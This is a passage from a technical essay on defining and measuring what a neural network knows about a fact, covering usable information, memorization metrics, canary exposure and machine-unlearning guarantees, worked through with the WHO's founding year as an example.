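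Both philosophers defined knowledge strictly to exclude lucky guesses. A stricter definition makes it easier to count as ignorant, but a developer who wants to keep a fact from an attacker needs a definition that makes it harder.

### Usable information

In a comment on Flint's opening post, Chloe Thompson tried to capture accessibility by measuring the knowledge that r contains about x as K(x) − K(x|r), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest that does so given r. She soon noticed that this measure counts the length of a program but ignores how long it takes to run. A program that tries every possible key to a cipher is short, but might have to run for longer than the age of the universe.

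Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that restricts the observer instead. They start with a *predictive family* V, which is the set of prediction methods the observer is able to use. Each method f takes either some side information x or nothing at all, written ∅, and gives a probability to every possible value of Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best method in the family:

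H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f\[∅\](y)],

where "inf" means the lowest value that methods in V can reach or approach. The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues also require that the observer can always ignore x, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

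When we ask what a network knows, X is the weights and Y is the fact. If V contains only people who type ordinary questions, a model that always refuses to discuss the WHO holds no usable information about the WHO's founding year. It may hold a full bit of usable information for a family that includes people who fine-tune the model before they question it. Suppressed information can therefore be described as information that a powerful family can use but ordinary users cannot. If the fact is absent, so that the weights are independent of it, the usable information is zero for every family.

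Usable information can increase through computation, whereas mutual information cannot. Shannon's theory contains a theorem, the data processing inequality, by which no function t can add information about Y to X:

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Usable information can break this rule. Suppose the weights contain two random bits, A and B, and the fact is Y = A ⊕ B. The two bits determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is 1 bit. Suppose also that V contains only methods that add up weighted inputs and turn the total into a probability. No weighted sum can separate matching bits from differing ones, so the best such method gives each answer a probability of one half, and the usable information is zero. If someone first computes A ⊕ B and passes on the result, a method in V can predict Y from it, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information stays the same because it is defined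 for an observer who could already have done that computation.

Xu and colleagues give decryption as their example. To a reader with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain one, but any realistic reader can use far more of the information once the message is decrypted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this to neural networks, whose internal activity may hold a lot of information in a form too convoluted for a given predictor to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. It had only the rules and a training algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. Its weights contain little that was not already implicit in that description, but no player could have used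 the description directly to play so well.

The strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested could not recall some facts without reasoning first. Those facts are less usable when the model must answer immediately, so the family V has to specify how much reasoning the model may do before it answers.

One can also divide usable information among single cases, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) does. For one set of weights w and the true answer y, the pointwise value is

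log₂ f′\[w\](y) − log₂ f\[∅\](y),

where f′ and f are the methods in V that predict best on average with and without the weights. If the inspector starts at even odds and gives the true year a probability of 90% after looking at the weights, the value is +0.85 bits. If the weights mislead the inspector into giving the true year only 10%, it is −2.32 bits. An inspector who is right nine times in ten therefore averages 0.53 bits, the same figure as before. The formula scores a single network, but choosing the best methods still requires many networks from worlds with different founding years.

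Xu and colleagues prove that samples can give a reliable estimate of usable information if V is simple enough. The error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Here each sample would be an entire training run, so halving the error would mean training four times as many models.

### An encrypted founding year

The differences between these definitions are clearer for an encrypted fact than for any ordinary one. Suppose again that a coin flip decides whether the WHO began in 1948 or 1949, and that the weights contain the answer only in encrypted form. Two kinds of cipher matter here.

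With a one-time pad, the year is a single bit Y, the key is a random bit K, and the weights store C = Y ⊕ K. With an ordinary cipher, the weights instead store an encrypted page about the WHO, and the key is 128 bits long. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and recognise the correct one, because only that key turns the page into sensible English. At a trillion keys a second, this would take about 10¹⁹ years.

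| Where the key is | Mutual information, one-time pad | Mutual information, 128-bit key | Usable information, either cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| In the weights | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit for a reader who can find and apply the key |
| With someone else | 0 bits, but 1 bit given the key | 1 bit | 1 bit for the key holder, 0 bits for others |

When the key no longer exists, nobody can read a page encrypted with either a one-time pad or an ordinary cipher, but only the one-time pad meets the zero-information definition. Dretske would agree that the encrypted page carries the information, because he holds that information exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. But he would deny that the network knows the year, because the information causes no belief. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012)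 makes a similar distinction. In its logic, an agent *implicitly* knows whatever follows from its data, and *explicitly* knows only what its own algorithm can compute. Someone who has the encrypted page but not the key knows the year implicitly at most.

The zeros in the last column depend on the choice of V. If V contains every program that runs reasonably fast, and the key is the same in every imagined training run, one of those programs has the correct key written into it. The formula will select that program even though nobody could find it, and the usable information will be a full bit. A missing key must therefore be represented by a key that varies from run to run, so that no single program works for all of them. Finzi and colleagues likewise specify an observer who lacks the secret key when they describe data that only look random.

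For the ordinary cipher, unlike the one-time pad, the zero may also be temporary. If someone finds a fast way to break the cipher, anyone who kept a copy of the model can read the year without any change to the weights.

If the key is in the weights as well, both ciphers leave a full bit of mutual information. With the one-time pad, however, neither C nor K alone contains any information about the year, so an auditor who examined them separately would not find it. The network itself knows the year only if it combines the two when it answers, so that its answer changes with the founding year, as Nozick requires. Even if the network doesn't combine them, an outsider who finds both can recover the year.

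Finding the information in the weights may take some insight. Halpern and Pucella describe a protocol in which an agent sends out the bits of its secret key one at a time. In a standard model, an eavesdropper can decrypt with keys she already has but cannot otherwise crack a cipher, and she never works out that she now has the key. Under a predictive family with the same limitation, the measured usable information would be zero bits for a network that contains both the encrypted year and its key.

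The zero-information definition has a gap in the remaining case, where someone else holds the key. With a one-time pad, the weights are independent of the year, so I(W;Y) = 0 and the model meets the definition. But the key holder can read the year from the weights, because I(W;Y|K) = 1. The key alone contains no information about the year, so the key holder learns it from the released model.

This could happen without anyone meaning to encrypt anything. Suppose there are two possible founding years, and a developer erases the true one by tossing a coin to decide whether to keep it or swap it for the other. The weights then hold zero bits about the true year, but if the developer's log records "keep" or "swap", anyone with both the log and the model can recover it. If the developer had instead picked the replacement year without regard to the true one, the log would reveal nothing about it.

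## Subtracting what could have been guessed

A model can also answer correctly even if no page in its training data stated the answer. Random choice is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, and a model can work out other answers using general skills. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. A model that has learned to multiply could produce all 31 without having stored that text. The *guessability* of a fact is how well one can predict it without the data that state it. Right answers are evidence of stored knowledge only to the extent that the model predicts the fact better than that.

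For a multiple-choice test, the correction is simple if every guess is random. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% implies it knows 20%. But if general knowledge or the wording of the options lets it rule out one wrong option on each question it guesses, those guesses succeed one time in three, and the same score implies it knows only 10%.

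Guessability may explain most of what looks like leaked personal data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave three multilingual models the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in their training data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, produced the right email address about 1% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the prompt and the address averaged 0.90 in these successes and 0.50 in the failures. The prompt often contained the person's name, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages.

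To check for guessing, Morris and colleagues trained models on web text without duplicates, then prompted them to complete passages from the training data and, as a control, passages from outside it. Once the training set was large enough, the models still completed some passages word for word, but they did so about equally often for both kinds.

### What an informed observer would still learn

One can build this correction into mutual information by telling the observer in advance everything that could be guessed. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, imagine an observer who knows P, the process that generates the data, but not the particular dataset X that came out of it. If M is the trained model, it tells this observer

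I(X;M|P) = H(X|P) − H(X|M,P).

Morris and colleagues adopt the same quantity under the name *unintended memorization*. They write Θ for the true source of the data and Θ̂ for the trained model:

H(X|Θ) − H(X|Θ,Θ̂).

(Θ without the hat is therefore not the model's weights, which Deeb and Roger wrote as θ.) Any other information the model holds about the dataset counts as generalization.

Suppose the source is a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. The dataset is ten tosses. A model that records all ten holds about 5.7 bits of information about them. About 1 bit of this is the direction of the bias, which the informed observer already knew. The other 4.7 bits, 0.47 for each toss, are unintended memorization. A model that records only which side came up more often has learned the bias with almost no unintended memorization.

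Brown and colleagues proved that, for some tasks, a learner cannot be accurate without memorizing. In one task, each example is a long string of bits that belongs to one of many groups. Each group fixes the bits at certain positions, and the rest are random. Often the learner gets only one example from a group and cannot tell which positions matter, so it has to keep the whole string, including the random bits, to recognize later members. Any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must retain a constant fraction of the information in its dataset, most of it irrelevant to the task. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also concludes that memorization is necessary in some problems of this kind when only one relevant example is available. For such tasks, a developer who insists on zero unintended memorization must accept a less accurate model.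 The theorem does not show that anyone could extract the random bits from the model in a reasonable time, although Brown and colleagues did recover examples from small networks with simple attacks.

The conditional definition is awkward for a fact like the WHO's founding year. If the source Θ is the world that produces web pages, it includes the year. An observer who knows Θ therefore knows the year, and even a model that states it on request has zero unintended memorization of it. Measuring ignorance of the year requires a Θ that does not determine it, as in the experimenter's coin example.

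### One text and two models

Like the zero-information definition, this one needs random quantities, and Morris and colleagues wanted a measure for one trained model and one text. They also wanted it to depend only on the finished model, not on how training might have gone. So they replaced entropy with Kolmogorov complexity K, the same shortest-program length that Chloe Thompson had used. With θ for a single reference model, which approximates the source, θ̂ for the trained model and x for the text, unintended memorization becomes

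K(x|θ) − K(x|θ,θ̂).

This is the number of bits that the trained model saves someone who already has the reference model. Morris and colleagues prove that its average stays within a constant of the entropy version when examples are drawn independently from a known source.

No program can calculate K in general, but a compression method gives an estimate. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, spends about −log₂ p bits on a text to which a model gives probability p. When both models are available, Morris and colleagues use whichever gives the text the higher probability. The estimate is then

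log₂ max{p(x|θ̂), p(x|θ)} − log₂ p(x|θ).

Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 1/16 and the tested model gives it 1/2. Encoding the answer takes 4 bits with the reference model and 1 bit with the tested model, so the tested model has memorized 3 bits. Strictly, the compressed file must also record which model to use, which takes up to one more bit. That is negligible for a long passage but not for a short answer.

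Now suppose a developer trains the tested model to avoid this answer, until its probability is 1/1000. Encoding the answer with the tested model would take about 10 bits, so the estimate uses the reference model's 4 bits instead, and the memorized amount is 4 − 4 = 0 bits. But the weights may still hold the fact, and a little fine-tuning might bring the probability back to 1/2. The low probability can even reveal the answer, as with the eraser that always wrote the other year. If there are sixteen candidates and the other fifteen share the remaining probability equally, the right answer is the least likely one.

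This is partly a fault of the estimate. The definition allows the shortest program to do anything with the tested model, including fine-tune it or decode its internal activity. However, the program's own length also counts. If such a program takes 1,000 bits to write, using it to save 4 bits on one answer would increase the total length, so even the exact definition would give about zero for that answer alone. For 1,000 suppressed answers, the same program could save up to 4,000 bits, for a net saving of up to 3,000. The measured memorization of a suppressed fact therefore depends on how many other facts are measured with it.

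### How many bits a weight can hold

The probability of guessing random data correctly is known exactly, so nobody has to choose a reference model. Morris and colleagues used such data to measure how much a network can store. They trained language models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704 bits. They took the dataset's total number of bits and subtracted the number needed to encode it with the trained model.

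The models memorized small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.9 million weights memorized about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) followed the same approach and got a much lower figure of 0.785 bits per weight, with a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825. Their networks were far smaller, with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 weights. Each had to learn one random label for every four-token input, and only the bits in the labels counted. Song and Ye also used strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. Both tend to discourage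 memorization. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Both figures measure how much the trained networks stored, so better training might raise them.

How much a network memorizes depends on how long it trains. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight assumed 1,000 repetitions of each fact. With 100 repetitions, the estimate was 1 bit. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 repetitions and searched extensively for good training settings. In their one-layer networks, the width needed to learn N random facts grew only with the logarithm of N. However, the networks also had a table with a row of weights for every entity, and in these experiments the table grew with the number of facts. Earlier training may also affect memorization. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization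 scaling laws in transformers* (2026), training on random sequences reduces the number of repetitions that a model needs to memorize a new one.

We can infer little about any single fact from a model's capacity limit. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues cite a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.002 bits per token, so it can store almost nothing specific to most passages. But picking one founding year out of a century takes only 6.64 bits, and models do not divide their storage evenly. In a model trained on mostly English web text, the most memorized passages were typically those with the rarest words, and many were in Japanese or Chinese. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token.

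### Planted secrets

A developer can also make guessability known in ordinary training data, by planting random secrets in it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, call such secrets *canaries*. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then compared the probability of this sentence with that of the same sentence containing any other nine-digit number. Because they had drawn the number at random from a set R of 10⁹ possibilities, nobody without access to the model or its training data could guess it better than chance. They ranked all the candidates from most to least probable and defined

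exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank.

The canary came first, which gives the maximum exposure of log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9 bits.

Exposure measures how much the model shortens the search for a secret. Guessing without the model takes about |R|/2 guesses on average, while following the model's ranking takes as many guesses as the secret's rank. If the model has learned nothing about the secret, every rank is equally likely. The median exposure is then 1, and the chance of an exposure of at least k is about 2⁻ᵏ, so an exposure of 10 or more would occur by luck about one time in a thousand.

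The ranking can reveal a secret that ordinary prompting would miss. In Carlini and colleagues' model, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the canary began with 2, so always choosing the most likely next digit would not have found it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure to detect slight increases in a secret's likelihood in fine-tuned language models, even when the models do not generate the secret.

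Suppression can make this measure misleading too. An exposure of 0 means the secret ranks last among all the candidates. With a billion candidates, this almost never happens by chance, and anyone who looked at the bottom of the list would find the secret immediately. Yet *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, interprets an exposure of 0 as no memorization.

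Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. They planted canaries of five or seven words between 1 and 10,000 times in its training data and trained it on a billion word sequences. The model showed no sign of memorizing the rarest canaries. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which made it about 1,000 times more likely than a random phrase of the same form but still far from the most likely. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a planted number after four insertions.

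Results like these show how readily a training procedure stores arbitrary strings, and a developer can use them to choose a safer procedure. They do not show whether a model knows the WHO's founding year, because nobody chose that year at random and inserted it into the training data. For facts like that, researchers have to estimate how easily the answer could be guessed.

### Whose guess counts

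Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorize a German paragraph. The German speaker could have predicted many of the words anyway, so their recitation relies less on memory. Reference models also differ in how much they can predict. Suppose again that the tested model gives an answer a probability of 1/2. If the reference model gives it 1/16, the tested model has memorized 3 bits. A stronger reference model that gives it 1/4 reduces this to 1 bit, and one that gives it 3/4 reduces it to zero, though the tested model's weights are the same each time.

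For web text, Morris and colleagues tried two reference models. One was the same size as the tested model but trained on their entire dataset. The other, the "oracle", was whichever model predicted the text best, and it could be much larger. (Some unlearning papers use "oracle" for a model retrained without the forgotten data.) Measured against the oracle, memorization rose as the training set grew, then fell as the tested models began to generalize and to predict the text less well than the oracle did.

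The first reference model's training data included the tested model's. This may do little harm when testing a passage that appears once among billions, but the reference model will assign a fact stated on thousands of pages as high a probability as the tested model does. The subtraction then removes the knowledge that a developer wants to detect. A reference model for testing ignorance should therefore lack the fact and otherwise be as capable as possible.

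Models trained without a given text can differ in how well they predict it, so a memorization score depends on which one is used for comparison. *Counterfactual memorization* compares a model trained on a string with one trained without it, and Ghosh and colleagues make the comparison at the same stage of training. They propose a stricter measure, *contextual memorization*, which uses the lowest error that the second model reaches at any stage and so can never give a higher score. Suppose the first model's error on the string is 1 bit, while the second model's is 2 bits at the same stage and 1.25 bits at its lowest. Both measures divide the difference in error by the second model's error, so counterfactual memorization is 50% and contextual memorization is 20%.

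The choice of standard can reverse the order in which strings count as memorized. Ghosh and colleagues found that a model trained on an artificial language reached a fixed error threshold soonest on the most frequent of three strings. By the contextual measure, the model memorized that string last, because it had learned most of the same rules from other strings.

Artificial languages also make it possible to calculate how well anyone could guess from the rules alone, which nobody has done for English. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), complete knowledge of the grammar saves 14.51 bits per sequence compared with a naive model. If a model saves more than that on its training strings, the excess must come from memory of particular strings, because a better grasp of the grammar could not produce it.

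Training a separate reference model for every fact is expensive. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid this by using the tested model as its own reference. For a passage that begins with p and continues with s, they compute

P(s|p) / P(s),

where P(s) is the average probability of s after thousands of other beginnings taken from the training data. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", for example, the name may simply be a common placeholder. In two families of models, 55–90% of the sequences that earlier tests would have called memorized did not pass this stricter test. On 50 passages from Wikipedia, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, which required a separate training run for each passage.

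This shortcut suits copyright and privacy questions better than questions about what a model does not know. One of the lowest-scoring passages contains the words "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski". A model that can supply the name of the Watergate prosecutor knows something about him, whether or not it memorized that passage. The score misses this knowledge because both probabilities in the ratio come from the same weights, so anything that makes the name likely everywhere cancels out.

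### What the forget set adds

In unlearning, the retain set can provide the standard instead. *Forgetting-MarI* aims to remove only *marginal information*, meaning what the forget set adds to the retain set. Suppose a model has trained on reports of the same event from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, but its developer has permission to use only the *Post*'s. The developer should remove the phrasing and details that only the *Times* supplied, but can keep the facts that both papers reported.

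To measure marginal information, let p_r be the model's next-token probabilities averaged over retained passages, and p_d the average over retained and forgotten passages together. A fair coin Z decides which of these two distributions generates a token X, and a detector tries to work out from the token how the coin fell. At each position in the text, the marginal information is

I(X;Z) = ½ KL(p_d‖m) + ½ KL(p_r‖m), where m = ½(p_d + p_r).

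The full measure averages this over positions. If the measure is zero, the detector can do no better than chance. At 0.01 bits, even the best detector is right at most 56% of the time. The method fine-tunes the model to lower the measure while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

In tests on two small language models, the unlearned models predicted retained, forgotten and unseen text about as accurately as models fine-tuned on the retain set alone. A method for detecting training data also gave similar results for both kinds of model. One test used sentences from a Harry Potter book that was probably in the comparison model's original training data, so an unlearned model that matches the comparison model may still contain information about the book.

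The measure also depends on averages over many passages, which can hide individual facts. Suppose half of the forgotten passages lead up to "1948" and the other half to "1949", and the retained passages are split the same way. The averages for the two sets can then be identical, making the marginal information zero, even if the model completes every forgotten passage with the right year.

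## Retraining from scratch without the data

The most direct way to find out what a model could guess without the forget set is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Much unlearning research uses this retrained model as its standard.

Because training is random, the standard compares distributions of weights rather than individual networks. Let A be the training algorithm, and let U be a procedure that takes a trained model and a forget set F and returns new weights. Let R be the dataset D with F removed. Yoon and colleagues call unlearning *exact* if U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(R) for every D and every F within it.

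A developer can always meet this standard by training a new model on R, but for a large model that takes a lot of computation. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reduce it. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate network on each part and combines the networks' answers, so that deleting one record means retraining only one network. With twenty equal parts, that takes about a twentieth of the computation. Even this can be too much, so many methods adjust the existing weights and aim only to get close to A(R).

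### How close is close enough

The usual way to define "close" comes from *differential privacy*, a family of guarantees that limit how much an algorithm's output can depend on any one person's record. Write U for the unlearned weights. The procedure satisfies *(ε,δ)-unlearning* if, for every set W of possible weights,

Pr[U ∈ W] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(R) ∈ W] + δ,

Pr[A(R) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε Pr[U ∈ W] + δ.

When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. If δ = 0 and ε = 0.5, no set of weights can be more than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. If a coin toss decides whether an observer receives an unlearned model or a retrained one, the observer starts at even odds, and seeing the weights can shift those odds to at most 1.65 to 1. The observer can therefore name the right procedure with a probability of at most 1.65/2.65, or about 62%, which amounts to 0.04 bits of information.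 At ε = 3 the limit rises to 95%, so the guarantee is weak.

The other parameter, δ, permits rare failures of any size. Suppose a procedure retrains the model properly 99 times in 100 and otherwise returns the original weights. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, although it deletes nothing for one user in a hundred.

Papers also differ in how much the guarantee covers. In its strong form, it holds for every dataset and every forget set. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on the first unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, defines it for one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set, so a method that meets it may still fail on the next deletion. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), provable methods exist for convex models, where any local minimum of the training error is also a global minimum, and for other models if the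 developer alters the training or assumes idealised conditions. For ordinary neural networks, researchers mostly estimate by experiment how far the unlearned model is from a retrained one.

### A guarantee against every readout

Golatkar and colleagues measure closeness by KL divergence. They call anything that an observer computes from the weights a *readout*. It might be the network's error on the forgotten images, or the time it takes to relearn them. For a readout f, their procedure S succeeds if

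KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | R) ) = 0

for some procedure S₀ that does not depend on the forget set. S₀ serves as a certificate that someone could have obtained the same readings without those data. If S₀ were allowed to use the forget set, it could train a fresh model on all of D, and the original model would pass without any change.

They also prove a lemma that holds for every f:

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | R) ) ≤ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | R) ).

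Computing f can hide differences between weights but cannot create them, so if the divergence between the weights themselves is zero, every readout passes.

The divergence on the left, averaged over forget sets, is also their upper limit on the information a readout reveals about an attribute Y of the forgotten data. By the lemma, the divergence between the weights limits this information for every readout. In practice this limit can be very loose. After trying to remove 100 face images from a small classifier, they estimated the divergence between the weights at roughly 3,000 nats, or about 4,300 bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about the images, so the estimate doesn't rule out that an observer could answer thousands of such questions, though it doesn't show that anyone could.

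KL divergence is stricter about rare failures than (ε,δ)-unlearning. If one run in a hundred returns weights that retraining could never produce, the divergence is infinite.

Golatkar and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy than exact unlearning in another respect. They point out that a procedure can meet it by setting every weight to a constant, because S₀ can use the same constants. To exclude such useless networks, they minimise a weighted sum of the divergence and the error on the retain set. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) likewise requires only that the unlearned model match the output of some retraining algorithm. Yoon and colleagues instead fix the comparison to the training procedure that produced the original model.

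The standard definition of unlearning can exclude methods that seem harmless. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of a developer who trains on a small core subset of the data and handles a deletion by retraining on that subset without the deleted records. The new model has never trained on those records, but it still fails the standard definition, presumably because starting over with all the retained data could have led to a different core subset.

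### What a single example adds

Retraining also gives a way to measure what a model learned from one example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorization of a labelled example x as

mem(x) = Pr[A(D) labels x correctly] − Pr[A(D without x) labels x correctly].

Retraining from scratch without the data is the original form of counterfactual memorization. Suppose that 90% of networks trained with x label it correctly, and 60% of those trained without it do. The score is the difference, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when its score exceeds some constant such as 0.5, so the label of x would not count as memorized. Most networks learn to label x correctly from the other examples alone.

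Feldman argued that accurate models memorize because some kinds of example are rare. In one calculation, a learner sees 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, a few of them common and most of them rare. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their type. These are the examples whose deletion makes a difference, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

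The score also gives developers a target for deleting x. Since 60% of retrained networks label x correctly, 60% of unlearned networks should too. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, anything from 36% to 76% is acceptable. A procedure has removed too little if 90% of its networks still label x correctly, and too much if only 10% do. An unlearned model should often get deleted examples right, just as Golatkar and colleagues' retrained networks still recognised about 85% of the deleted faces.

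However, a page can score low even when the network has learned its content. Suppose a dataset contains two identical pages, and a model predicts their text with an accuracy of 0.9 if it was trained on at least one copy and 0.1 if it was trained on neither. Removing both copies lowers the accuracy by 0.8, but removing only one changes nothing, so each page scores zero. Similarly, any one of the thousands of pages that give the WHO's founding year as 1948 would score about zero, even if the model reliably states the year.

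Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the score to running text. They measured the share of tokens a model predicts correctly instead of whether it predicts the correct label, and averaged over random subsets of the data instead of removing one document from the whole. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models trained on a given document with those that were not.

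Sampling this way changes how duplicates affect the score. When a model's quarter of the data leaves out one of two identical pages, it also leaves out the other about three times in four. The average accuracy without the page is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the score is 0.6, whereas Feldman's formula gives zero. If the page had ten other copies, a model would rarely miss them all, and the score would fall to about 0.05. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that two stock-market reports written from the same template scored 0.04, while an unusual news text in capital letters scored 0.65. Some of the hardest texts also scored low because even the models trained on them predicted them badly, so a score near zero does not show whether models can predict a text.

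### When a retrained model still holds the answer

Deeb and Roger's definition asks for zero mutual information between the weights and an answer, while the retraining standard asks for a match with A(R). To see how these are related, let a coin toss Y decide again whether the WHO began in 1948 or 1949, and let both the forget set and the retain set depend on Y. If unlearning is exact, the new weights have the distribution of A(R) whatever the dataset was. Therefore

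I(U; Y) = I(A(R); Y) ≤ I(R; Y),

where the inequality holds because training cannot add information about Y that the retain set lacks. If the retain set carries no trace of the answer, the right-hand side is zero and exact unlearning guarantees zero information. If there is a trace, the guarantee is gone. The weights might still hold nothing, but only if training happened to miss the trace.

Approximate unlearning gives a weaker result even when the retain set is free of traces. With δ = 0, applying the definition once in each world yields

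Pr[U ∈ W | 1948] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(R) ∈ W] ≤ e^(2ε) Pr[U ∈ W | 1949].

The allowance doubles, because the two unlearned models may differ from the retrained one in opposite directions. At ε = 0.5, an observer guessing the year can be right up to 73% of the time, rather than 62%.

If the retain set includes the page about the WHO's fiftieth anniversary in 1998, it carries a trace of the founding year. An unlearned model can then answer "1948" and still match a retrained one, although I(R; Y) is 1 bit if the page would have said 1999 in the other world. Yoon and colleagues accept this. They say that a correctly unlearned model should be able to give answers that the retained data support, and that a developer who wants the model not to answer is asking for something other than unlearning.

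Golatkar and colleagues' inequality does not rule this case out, because it holds the retain set fixed. When the retain set varies as well, exact unlearning guarantees only

I(U; Y | R) = 0.

The weights then tell nothing new to someone who already knows the whole retain set, but an attacker rarely does.

Deleting every mention of 1948 can reveal the WHO's founding year even without an anniversary page. Had the WHO begun in 1949, the developer would have deleted every mention of 1949 instead, so an observer can check which year is missing. If the model gives 1949 as the year NATO was founded but can't answer questions about the 1948 Olympics in London, the deleted year was 1948. The retain set contains information about the answer because the developer used the answer to choose what to delete. Deleting every mention of either year would avoid this, but would leave the model with less knowledge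 of history.

Deletion requests can leave traces too. If a released model outputs "1948" and some readers withdraw their own records in response, the remaining records depend on that output. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) shows that when requests can depend on earlier releases, a deletion method can protect deleted records only if it also protects the privacy of existing ones. It also describes methods that satisfy an unlearning guarantee but keep internal records of the deleted data, which later model releases eventually reveal.

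Conversely, a model can hold zero information about a fact and still not match a model retrained without the data. This is obvious for a network of constants or random noise, but it can also happen with a working model. Suppose a developer removes all trace of the WHO's founding year but leaves the exact wording of a deleted page about its headquarters. The weights hold zero bits about the year, yet they differ from those of a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses a test of statistical independence in place of the retrained model, and proves that passing the test implies approximate unlearning if the model also stays useful enough.

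Matching a retrained model may require the original model to store more information. Suppose a model consists of the largest number in its dataset. The datasets {5, 9} and {7, 9} both produce the model 9. If someone deletes the 9, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 7 for the second, but the correct result can't be determined from the original model alone. To handle the deletion without the retained data, the model would also have to store the second-largest number. Radić and colleagues prove lower bounds of this kind for several standard learning algorithms. They conclude that a model built to support deletion without access to the retained data may have to memorize more than an ordinary one.

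### Untraining and unlearning

Someone who submits ten pages that state the WHO's founding year may want one of two things. They may want the model to be as if those ten pages had never been in the training data, or they may want it not to know the year. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate names for these goals:

- *Untraining* a forget set F means producing a model indistinguishable from A(D without F).
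- *Unlearning* a concept or behaviour means producing a model indistinguishable from A(D without F*), where F* contains every example in D that captures the concept, and F contains only some of them.

In both cases the developer supplies only F. Untraining the ten pages barely changes a model trained on thousands of similar pages. An unlearning method has to generalise from the ten pages to the rest. The two goals are the same when F includes all of F*.

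Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a model that classifies shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it recognises neither shape.

They also say that if no example in the forget set has a high memorization score, untraining means leaving the model as it is. That is safe only if the retain set contains enough similar examples, because adding up individual scores doesn't give the effect of deleting a group. The two identical pages each scored zero, yet a model retrained without both would lose most of its accuracy on them.

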